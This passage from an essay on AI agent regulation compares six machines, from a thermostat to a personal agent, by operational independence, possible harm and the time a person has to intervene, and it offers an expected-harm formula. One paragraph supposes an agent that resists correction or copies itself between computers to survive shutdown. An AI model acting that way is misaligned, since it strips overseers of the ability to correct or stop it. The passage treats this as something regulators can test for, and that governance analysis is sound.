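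Control of internal state has the opposite problem. If any influence of the past on the present is enough, all six machines qualify. A stricter test might cover only machines that change their own rules in use. It would include a thermostat that learns a household's habits but miss the two machines in the table most likely to kill someone, an ordinary mine and a taxi whose software stays fixed between updates.

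A threshold of goal autonomy would probably exclude all six, though lawyers could argue at length about the personal agent. A threshold of self-maintenance would produce the strangest result, because the vacuum comes closer to meeting it than the land mine does.

Goals and self-maintenance could still matter for future machines. An agent with aims of its own might resist correction, and one that earned money and moved between computers could survive an attempt to shut it down. Either trait would make it harder for people to intervene, so regulators have a reason to test for both without making them the threshold for every rule.

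### Possible harm and the time to step in

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (influence on the world), goal complexity, and generality (the range of areas in which an agent can act). They use these dimensions to profile systems such as AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. AlphaGo picks every move without help, but its moves affect only the Go board. A Waymo car also works in a narrow area, but it can hit and injure people.

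Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still want regulators to distinguish degrees of autonomy. Standards that are the same for an agent that follows a fixed workflow and one that acts independently will be needlessly strict for some agents or dangerously lax for others. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) makes a similar proposal that combines autonomy with the complexity of an agent's decisions, its adaptability and its potential impact.

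Adding possible harm removes the thermostat and the vacuum from a rule based on operational independence, and keeps the mine and the taxi. Harm alone would not be a good threshold for special rules, however, because it would also cover chainsaws and cars with drivers. The specific danger of an autonomous machine is that nobody may be in a position to notice a mistake and stop it. A simple way to combine the two is:

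expected harm = number of errors × harm per error × share of errors that nobody stops in time

Suppose a personal agent makes 1,000 payments a month and gets one in 200 wrong, and each error loses its user $100. If nobody checks, the five errors a month lose her $500. If she has to approve each payment and catches 80 percent of the errors, she loses $100. If she barely looks and catches only 10 percent, she loses $450, although the agent has no more formal independence. A limit of $20 on each payment would cap the loss from five errors at $100 without any approvals.

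The time available for stepping in differs greatly among the six machines.

| Machine | Serious harm it could do | Can a person step in? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Frozen pipes | Usually, since a house takes hours to cool |
| Land mine | Death or injury | No, it explodes at once |
| Robot vacuum | Damage to a floor or furniture | Often not, but the stakes are low |
| Driverless taxi | A fatal crash | Rarely, once a crash is seconds away |
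| Coding agent | Deleted or leaked data | Yes, if the developer reads requests before approving them |
| Personal agent | Lost money or a leaked secret | Yes, for actions that wait for approval |

A driverless taxi usually has to be safe before it goes on the road, because a remote employee can advise a stopped car but may not react in time to a child in front of a moving one. Testing and authorization therefore do more good than requiring someone to watch. An ordinary landmine also acts too fast for a person to intervene, but testing cannot make it able to recognize a child, so a ban is easier to justify.

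Engineers can often give people time to stop or undo a software agent's actions. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a coding agent can back up files before deleting them. A regulator could require such measures only for actions that are otherwise hard to reverse. If a person would still be too slow, an automatic limit or one of the Etzionis' guardians might stop the action.

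Thresholds based on harm and time do not address the moral concern about weapons or the concern about public authority. A program that issues debt notices, for example, could fall below any such threshold, because the sums may be small and an official may have weeks to withdraw a wrongful notice. If a legislature wants an official to decide whether to issue a notice, it has to require that by law, however simple the program is.
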